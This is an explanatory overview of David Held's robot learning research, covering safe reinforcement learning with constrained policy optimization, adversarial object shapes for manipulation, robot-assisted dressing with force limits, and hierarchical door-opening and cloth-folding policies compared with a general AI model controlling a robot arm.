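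They compared CPO with TRPO, TRPO plus a fixed penalty, and primal-dual optimization (PDO). PDO raises the penalty if the cost in the previous round was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below.

TRPO on its own broke the limits, which confirmed that the most rewarding behavior was unsafe. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly to it in the two point-mass tasks. PDO usually reached the limit eventually but often overshot or overcorrected first. In the ant's Circle task, its cost jumped near round 350, when the ant learned to run and the penalty could not rise fast enough. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its size. In the same task, a penalty of 1 led to enormous costs, while with a penalty of 5 the ant never learned to earn any reward.

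In every task except Gather with the point mass, the researchers used CPO with an additional neural network that predicted whether the robot was about to enter an unsafe state. They added this predicted risk to the cost, which left a safety margin. CPO still nearly met the true limit without the added risk.

Joshua Achiam, then at Berkeley, is the paper's first and corresponding author. Held is second, followed by Tamar and Abbeel. The paper does not list individual contributions, so Held's share of the work is unclear. The acknowledgments credit Peter Chen with independently deriving an equivalent bound.

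### Safety Gym and later comparisons

Two years later, Achiam helped overturn one of the paper's main results. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO on Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks in which a robot crosses a cluttered area to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of TRPO and of proximal policy optimization (PPO), another standard algorithm. These versions adjust a penalty during training, much as PDO does. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, relative to PPO without a limit.

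| Method | Reward | Excess over the limit | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either Lagrangian method, but it went well over the limit, while the Lagrangian methods came close to meeting it. Ray and colleagues blamed CPO's overshoot on approximation errors and inferred that these tasks were harder than the earlier ones. In its announcement, OpenAI called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO."

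The test put CPO at some disadvantage because the researchers left out the network that predicts danger. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since CPO had nearly met its limits without the network in 2017. The Lagrangian methods were sometimes safe because they achieved very little. They earned at most 5% of the reward that PPO earned without a limit when tested with Doggo, a four-legged robot. CPO earned 55%, but exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did.

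All these methods learn only from their latest attempts, and Ray and colleagues write that such algorithms must "continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them." CPO can reduce the number of accidents during training, but it still has to learn from some.

CPO now serves mainly as a baseline for newer methods. The documentation for OmniSafe, a safe reinforcement learning library, lists it in *On-Policy Algorithms* alongside methods published as late as 2022. Researchers are still developing ways to test such methods, including *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark designed for speed.

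### Leaving safety to a planner

At Carnegie Mellon, Held and his students tried moving responsibility for safety entirely out of the learned policy. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, divided the work among three parts. A learned policy picks the next sub-goal. A planner, which does not learn, computes a smooth path toward it that keeps a set distance from every known obstacle. If the planner cannot reach the sub-goal safely, the path stops short of it. A third part moves the robot along the path.

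If the planner and the path-following part work properly, every sub-goal the policy can choose leads to a safe movement. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy for reward alone, without a cost limit. The CPO paper had mentioned earlier research on self-driving cars that used a similar division, in which a neural network learned what the car should try to do and a separate planner enforced safety.

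Yang and colleagues used the box-pushing tasks from Safety Gym and added two robot types. They allowed zero unsafe steps instead of the usual 25. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of unsafe steps per episode. Tasks marked 2 have more obstacles.

| Task | New method | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass 1 | 55%, 0.00 | 11%, 28.00 | 5%, 0.00 |
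| Point 1 | 84%, 0.00 | 77%, 5.04 | 8%, 1.39 |
| Car 1 | 88%, 0.00 | 83%, 14.44 | 11%, 3.64 |
| Ant 1 | 79%, 0.48 | 2%, 9.35 | 0%, 0.00 |
| Point 2 | 57%, 0.00 | 40%, 27.40 | 2%, 4.73 |
| Car 2 | 58%, 0.25 | 38%, 41.58 | 0%, 7.28 |

CPO had the second-highest success rate on every task, but it was never safe by this standard. The new method had an advantage because its designers specified which objects were harmful and how to plan around them. The planner seems to account for the difference in safety. When the researchers replaced it with a policy trained to reach sub-goals safely, the robot took between 7 and 40 unsafe steps per episode on the three tasks they tried.

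Planning made the new method slow, at an average of 0.083 seconds per decision, roughly 500 times as long as CPO took. CPO was designed to keep a robot safe during training, but the new method took some unsafe steps in that phase, when the researchers used a simpler planner setting to save time and encourage exploration.

In a test on a real robot arm, the new method pushed a box past hazards to its goal in 8 of 10 layouts, while TRPO-Lagrangian never succeeded. Neither method caused safety violations, so the test showed a difference in ability but not in safety. The new method assumes that obstacles stand still. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that errors in perception or in following the path can still lead to unsafe behavior.

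### Searching for shapes that cause failure

A policy can also fail because an object differs slightly from those it was trained on. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches for such objects. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Held and Erickson jointly advised the project.

The program starts with a 3D model of an object that the policy handles well. It selects some points on the surface to move and others to hold still, often with suggestions from an AI model that can interpret images, and bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit. It then tests a batch of altered objects in a simulator, keeps those on which the policy does worst, changes them slightly and repeats the process. It needs no access to the policy's internal workings. Across 22 household objects, the altered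 shapes reduced grasping success in simulation by an average of 76%, or 58% when the researchers allowed only small changes.

They then 3D-printed two altered USB plugs and had a real robot try to insert each one 40 times. The robot's success rate was 90% with the normal plug but only 22.5% and 55% with the altered ones. After retraining in simulation, its success rates with the altered plugs rose to 90% and 82.5%. Its success rate at grasping household objects also fell when the objects were altered, from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver.

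Goel and colleagues retrained a separate policy for each altered plug and, on the real robot, tested each policy only on that plug and the normal one, so the results do not show whether either policy would work with another unfamiliar plug. They reported that retraining preserved performance on the normal plug, but in simulation one of the two policies fell from 96% to 87.5%. The program also cannot identify why a shape causes failure.

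### Held's statements on safety

Held's faculty profile lists safety among the questions in his manipulation research, alongside multi-task learning, robust learning and sim-to-real transfer. In his papers, safety means preventing physical harm and failure. For example, his lab uses force limits when a robot dresses a person. In 2017, Held and colleagues linked their torque-limit method to two problems from the wider AI safety literature: exploring without causing serious harm, and coping with situations unlike those in training. They wrote that the method was "not a complete solution to the robot safety problem." R-PAD's research page has no separate theme for safety and lists CPO under reinforcement learning algorithms.

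Held's CV also lists "Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives," a 2017 conference paper with S. H. Huang, Abbeel and A. D. Dragan on how robots can show people what they are trying to achieve. A journal version followed in 2018. Held's profile and the safety papers described here contain no statement about regulation or wider risks from AI.

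## Teaching robots to handle cloth, doors and unfamiliar objects

Cloth is hard for robots to handle because it hides much of its own surface and moves in complicated ways, which makes planning ahead difficult. R-PAD works on deformable objects for these reasons, according to its research page.

When the lab began this work, researchers were testing their methods on different tasks and simulators, which made results hard to compare. *SoftGym* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) offered a common set of ten simulated tasks with rope, cloth and fluids, such as spreading out a crumpled cloth or pouring water into a cup. The simulator represents cloth as a grid of particles joined by springs, so it takes hundreds or thousands of numbers to describe the cloth's state fully. On many of the tasks, algorithms that received only camera images did much worse than those given the true state from the simulator.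 The lab later used SoftGym to train robots to dress people.

### Dressing a person who holds still

In each of the lab's three main dressing studies, a robot pulls one sleeve up one arm. It starts with the garment's shoulder opening in its gripper, and a single depth camera records the scene.

In the first study, *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. The policy takes in a point cloud of the arm and garment, plus one point marking the gripper, and outputs a small movement and rotation of the gripper. Because the person holds still, the software can record the arm before the sleeve covers it and use that recording throughout. The reward is the distance the sleeve has traveled up the arm, with progress above the elbow counting five times as much to encourage turning the corner there. Penalties discourage excessive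 force and bringing the gripper too close to the person.

A single policy trained on all arm poses did badly, possibly because a movement that suits one pose can be wrong for another. The researchers therefore divided the poses into 27 groups and trained a separate "teacher" policy for each. They then trained one "student" policy to do the task while imitating the teachers, a technique called policy distillation. In simulation, the student covered 68% of the upper arm on average, compared with 34% for a policy trained without teachers. To prepare the student for real cameras, they cropped its point clouds and removed points, but still gave the teachers clean ones.

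On a manikin, the student policy succeeded in all 50 trials and the policy without teachers in none. The researchers then ran 510 trials with 17 people, 425 of them with the student policy, using five garments and five poses. The sleeve covered 86% of the arm on average, but only 57% of trials succeeded, which Wang and colleagues defined as the sleeve passing a mark 80% of the way up the upper arm. Average coverage overstates how well the system worked because the forearm is easier to cover than the upper arm. The policy without teachers covered 63% of the arm but succeeded in only about 1% of trials.

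### Adding a limit on force

The 2023 policy relied on vision alone, so it could not detect when a snagged sleeve was pulling on the person. Training it to use force readings in simulation would not have solved this, because simulators poorly compute the forces between cloth and a body. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) kept the vision policy and added a second network trained only on real measurements. That network uses the point cloud, the last five force readings and a proposed action to predict the force on the person one step ahead.

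At each step, the software generates a set of possible actions and discards those with a predicted force above 5.4 newtons, roughly the weight of a half-liter bottle of water. From the rest, it picks the action that the vision policy rates most probable:

maximize π(*a* | *o*) subject to predicted force(*o*, *F*, *a*) ≤ 5.4 N

Here *a* is the action, *o* is the point cloud and *F* is the recent force readings. In about 4% of steps, no action stayed within the limit, so the robot took the one with the lowest predicted force.

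The researchers trained the force network on 264 dressing trials with 11 people and tested the system on ten other people in 240 trials, split equally among three methods. With the force limit, the sleeve covered 81% of the arm, compared with 71% for the vision policy alone. Force exceeded the limit by an average of 0.09 newtons, compared with at least 0.34 newtons for the methods without it.

Limiting force also improved the dressing itself with real garments. Sun and colleagues explain that these stretch less and catch more easily than simulated ones, so the vision policy often got them stuck. Avoiding high forces also avoided snags. In simulation, where snags were rare, the limit slightly reduced coverage of the arm, from 77% to 74%. The researchers also simulated dressing with a Lagrangian method like those in the Safety Gym tests. It covered only 52% of the arm and needed about 8,300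 training runs in the simulator that stood in for the real world, compared with 225 for the new method.

### Dressing a moving arm

People who need help with dressing often cannot hold an arm still for a minute. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the requirement to stay still. The software could then no longer rely on an earlier recording of the arm, only on the part still visible outside the sleeve. Because the simulator was too unstable to model cloth on a moving arm, the researchers trained a policy on still arms in simulation and then adjusted it with real data.

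The researchers collected the data by running the simulation-trained policy in 192 trials with eight people who moved their arms. They had no ready-made reward because they couldn't directly measure how far the sleeve had gone outside a simulator. Instead, they used an AI model that interprets images to label which picture in each of 4,000 pairs showed more progress. For another 4,000 pairs, they assumed that the later picture in a trial showed more. They trained a reward model on both sets because the AI model's labels were noisy and the time-based labels were wrong whenever the sleeve got stuck. They then scored the recordings with the reward model and used them to retrain the policy without further trials.

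During this retraining, the policy also received the force reading. Small added layers convert the reading into numbers that scale and shift the network's visual features, so the same point cloud can lead to a different movement when the sleeve is pulling hard. In simulated tests with moving arms, the new policy covered 64% of the upper arm, compared with 44% when retrained without force and 49% when only the force layers were retrained. The 2024 method covered 37%, almost the same as vision alone, probably because it is hard to predict force without knowing where the arm will go next.

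The main test had 12 participants and 264 trials, of which 168 used the new policy and 96 used the two earlier ones. Participants made large movements meant to imitate the effects of tremors, muscle spasms and changes of posture, and in one condition they improvised. The retraining data did not include four of the seven motions or either of the garments. Participants rated whether the robot had dressed them successfully, comfortably, with appropriate force and despite their movements. They typically answered "agree" for the new policy and between "neutral" and "somewhat agree" for the earlier ones.

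| Policy | Arm | Participants | Trials with this policy | Average share of arm covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision (2023) | Still | 17 | 425 | 86% |
| Vision with a force limit (2024) | Still | 10 | 80 | 81% |
| Vision and force combined (2025) | Moving | 12 | 168 | 85% |

The studies used different garments and poses, so the rows are not a ranking. The 2024 study used only the harder garments and poses from 2023. No participant was older than 39, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were younger than the people likely to need the system. In the 2025 study, the participant's arm had to start within easy reach and moved mostly after the hand was in the sleeve. Each step took about a second, mainly because the software that finds the garment in the image was slow.

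### ArticuBot

Doors and drawers vary in size, handle and direction of opening, and a robot usually has to work these out from the outside. In *ArticuBot*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to open previously unseen cabinets, drawers, microwaves, ovens, dishwashers and fridges.

They used imitation learning, but a program produced the demonstrations. For each simulated object, it tried 120 ways of gripping the handle and planned a collision-free path to each one. The simulator contains the exact position of the hinge or rail, so the program could calculate the path the gripper had to follow as it pulled. It discarded failed attempts and kept the best of the rest, which gave 42,300 demonstrations on 322 objects.

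The policy is hierarchical. Its high-level part predicts where the gripper should be at the end of the current stage, first on the handle and then at the position where the door is open. It describes this sub-goal with four 3D points: the base of the hand, the two fingertips and the center of the grasp. Every point in the object's point cloud contributes a prediction, and the policy takes a weighted average:

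*g*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ (*p*ⱼ + *d*ⱼᵢ)

Here *g*ᵢ is one of the four gripper points, *p*ⱼ is a point on the object, *d*ⱼᵢ is the predicted displacement from one to the other, and *w*ⱼ is the weight. The network learned to put most of the weight on the handle before a grasp, although its training did not specify which parts of an object matter.

The low-level part receives the sub-goal and outputs the next small movement. It is a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into an action. Such a policy suits demonstrations in which several different movements would work equally well.

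Wang and colleagues tested the design on ten new objects in simulation, where a score of 1 meant opening the object as far as the demonstration did. Flat policies, which predict movements without a sub-goal, scored below 0.25, and more training data hardly helped them. The hierarchical policy scored 0.70 when trained on 200 objects. Replacing its low-level part with a conventional motion planner and controller cut the score to 0.24. The controller tended to pull straight toward the goal instead of following the door's arc, and the gripper slipped off the handle.

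The researchers then used the policy on real robots without further training. In these tests, a score of 1 meant that the robot opened the object as far as it could reach.

| Setting | Objects | Firm grasps | Opening score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm, first lab | 9 | 78% | 0.63 |
| Fixed arm, second lab | 4 | 85% | 0.59 |
| Mobile robot in kitchens, lounges and offices | 7 | 90% | 0.54 |

The mobile robot used a different make of arm from the one in the simulator. This was possible because the policy specifies movements of the gripper, not of the arm's joints. But the robot's arm had no force sensing, and it often shut down to protect its motors when the policy turned a door too sharply.

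ArticuBot opens the nearest door, and users cannot direct it to a different one. It fails on transparent and shiny objects. It also does not use information from earlier in an attempt, although some objects don't look the way they open. One dishwasher in the tests, for example, slid out like a drawer. Another 2025 paper on the RPAD Lab's publication list describes a program that handles this kind of ambiguity by considering several possible actions and choosing among them based on the results of past attempts.

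### GHOST

ArticuBot needed a simulator to produce its demonstrations. *GHOST* (Krishna, Eisner and colleagues, June 2026) applied a similar hierarchy to tasks, including folding clothes, that people demonstrated on a real robot or with their own hands.

GHOST's high-level part takes a written instruction and color and depth images from two cameras. It divides each image into patches and, for each patch, predicts positions for the same four gripper points and assigns a weight. ArticuBot averages such predictions, so if either of two door handles would be a good target, the result can be a point between them. GHOST instead picks one patch at random, with higher-weighted patches more likely, and uses only that patch's prediction.

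The low-level part is a diffusion policy that takes ordinary images as input, so the software converts the 3D sub-goal into image form. It projects gripper points into each camera's view and makes a heatmap for each point, where each pixel's value depends on its distance from that point. The policy receives these heatmaps alongside the camera images.

This kind of sub-goal applies to a human hand almost as well as to a gripper. Software tracks the hand in a video and marks corresponding points on the palm, thumb and index finger. Krishna and colleagues used such videos to train only the high-level part. They trained the low-level part only on robot demonstrations, so nobody had to convert finger movements into motor commands.

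They compared GHOST with a flat diffusion policy and with MimicPlay, an earlier hierarchical method. MimicPlay also learns from human video, but it encodes the plan as a list of numbers with no direct spatial meaning. The table gives success rates over 30 trials per method. The robot demonstrations did not cover the tasks marked "new."

| Task | Flat policy | MimicPlay | GHOST, robot data only | GHOST with human video |
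|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a plate on a table | 80.0% | 65.0% | 83.3% | 98.3% |
| Put a mug on a table (new) | 13.3% | 28.3% | 55.0% | 63.3% |
| Fold a baby's onesie | 10.0% | 46.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Fold an unfamiliar onesie (new) | 10.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| Hammer in a pin | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Fold a towel (new) | – | 16.7% | – | 36.7% |

The evidence for the hierarchy is strong on the harder tasks. Folding a onesie takes five folds in a row, and the flat policy usually managed the first two but rarely all five. Some of GHOST's lead came from a large image network that other researchers had trained. When a small network trained from scratch replaced it, GHOST still folded the onesie in 50% of ten trials, compared with 20% for the flat policy.

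The benefit of human video is less certain. It added 3 to 20 percentage points, but the margins of error reach about 17 points and overlap on every task except the plate, which had no human video.

Krishna and colleagues report that success falls steeply as unfamiliar tasks get longer, which they attribute to the high-level part. In a separate test, they trained the high-level part on 25 robot demonstrations of towel folding instead of human videos, and success rose from 40% to 90%. The low-level part was unchanged and had never been trained on towels. It could evidently fold them when given good sub-goals, but the high-level part did not handle the visual difference between a hand and a gripper well.

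Errors in hand tracking also limit the method, and a person has to mark the sub-goals in each human video. In robot demonstrations, the software finds them when the gripper opens or closes. That may not work for pouring or stirring, where the grip stays the same throughout.

### Predicting the scene

In a second line of work, the lab trains networks to predict how a whole scene will change. *Latent Particle World Models* (2026), by Held, Tamar and others, describes one such system, which finds objects in video. According to its abstract, the system accounts for randomness in how objects move, and its predictions can depend on a robot's actions, a written instruction or a picture of the goal. The researchers also used it for imitation learning.

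SPOT, a program described in a 2025 paper, searches for a sequence of object movements that would turn the current point cloud into one that meets the goal. It uses learned networks to generate candidate moves. SPOT outperformed a learned policy at rearranging several objects.

### Held's case for hierarchy

In the abstract of a June 2026 talk, posted by the University of Toronto's *Robotics Institute Seminar*, Held argues for hierarchical policies. He writes that generalist robot policies, which developers train on large amounts of internet data and recordings from many robots, "still lack the precision needed for robust real-world operation." He argues that robots must learn both levels of the hierarchy to become precise enough.

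ArticuBot and GHOST support the second claim in comparisons with flat policies trained for the same tasks, but they offer less evidence about large generalist policies. The ArticuBot researchers tested one, OpenVLA, and it failed to grasp or open any of nine objects. They attribute this to a shortage of similar tasks in its training data, which is a different weakness from imprecision.

Five months after the talk, an Apple study, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026), tested both claims more directly. The researchers gave control of a robot arm to Claude Opus 5.5, a general AI model with no special training for the task. The model examines camera images, writes code that moves the gripper along a path, checks the result and tries again if necessary. The researchers compared it with two learned robot policies, π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action. They call these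 policies "specialist" because they are built for robot control, but π0.5, at least, is the kind of policy Held calls "generalist."

Over 108 real trials of 12 tasks, the general model succeeded 104 times, FLUX 3 Action 49 times and π0.5 30 times. Part of the difference arose because the general model could restart the arm after a fault such as a collision, while a fault ended the trial for the other two. Without restarts, the general model still succeeded 94 times.

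The results support Held's view that broadly trained robot policies are not yet reliable. They support his diagnosis less strongly, because the policies often failed by picking up the wrong object, including one they had been instructed to leave alone, and better precision would not fix that error.

Held's claim that robots must learn a hierarchy over motion has less support. The general model works in stages, choosing where the gripper should go and leaving the joint movements to conventional software, but it learned neither part from robot demonstrations. In simulation, Bagherieh and colleagues also gave 13 models ready-made routines for grasping and placing. The routines raised the weakest models' scores by up to 17.6 percentage points but lowered those of the four strongest by up to 7.5, partly because they hid mistakes that the models could otherwise have corrected. Unlike Held's low-level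 policies, these routines were not learned, so this does not show that his would also hinder strong models.

The general model's success is also recent. On a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82.8% of attempts, while the older Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35.2%, below the best learned policies.

Held's approach is clearly faster. The general model took an average of 280 seconds per task, about three quarters of it spent on reasoning, while the two learned policies averaged 62 and 44 seconds on the trials they completed. GHOST computes its next movements in about 0.15 seconds. The general model also cannot change a movement once it has begun, which is a serious drawback when the robot is pulling a sleeve onto someone who may move. None of Apple's 12 tasks involved cloth or contact with a person.

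The two approaches have not been compared on the same test. Apple's study did not include ArticuBot or GHOST, and neither of those papers tested a general model in direct control of the arm. The closest comparison is with HarnessPAI, a system in which a general model directs a learned policy. HarnessPAI scored 96.5% to Apple's 95.2% on one simulated benchmark, and 96.3% to Apple's 100% on another. But HarnessPAI had practiced on the test tasks, and its learned policy was not one of Held's. Bagherieh and colleagues suggest that recordings of their slow system could be used to train faster policies, which would give learned control of motion a role even if general models do the planning.
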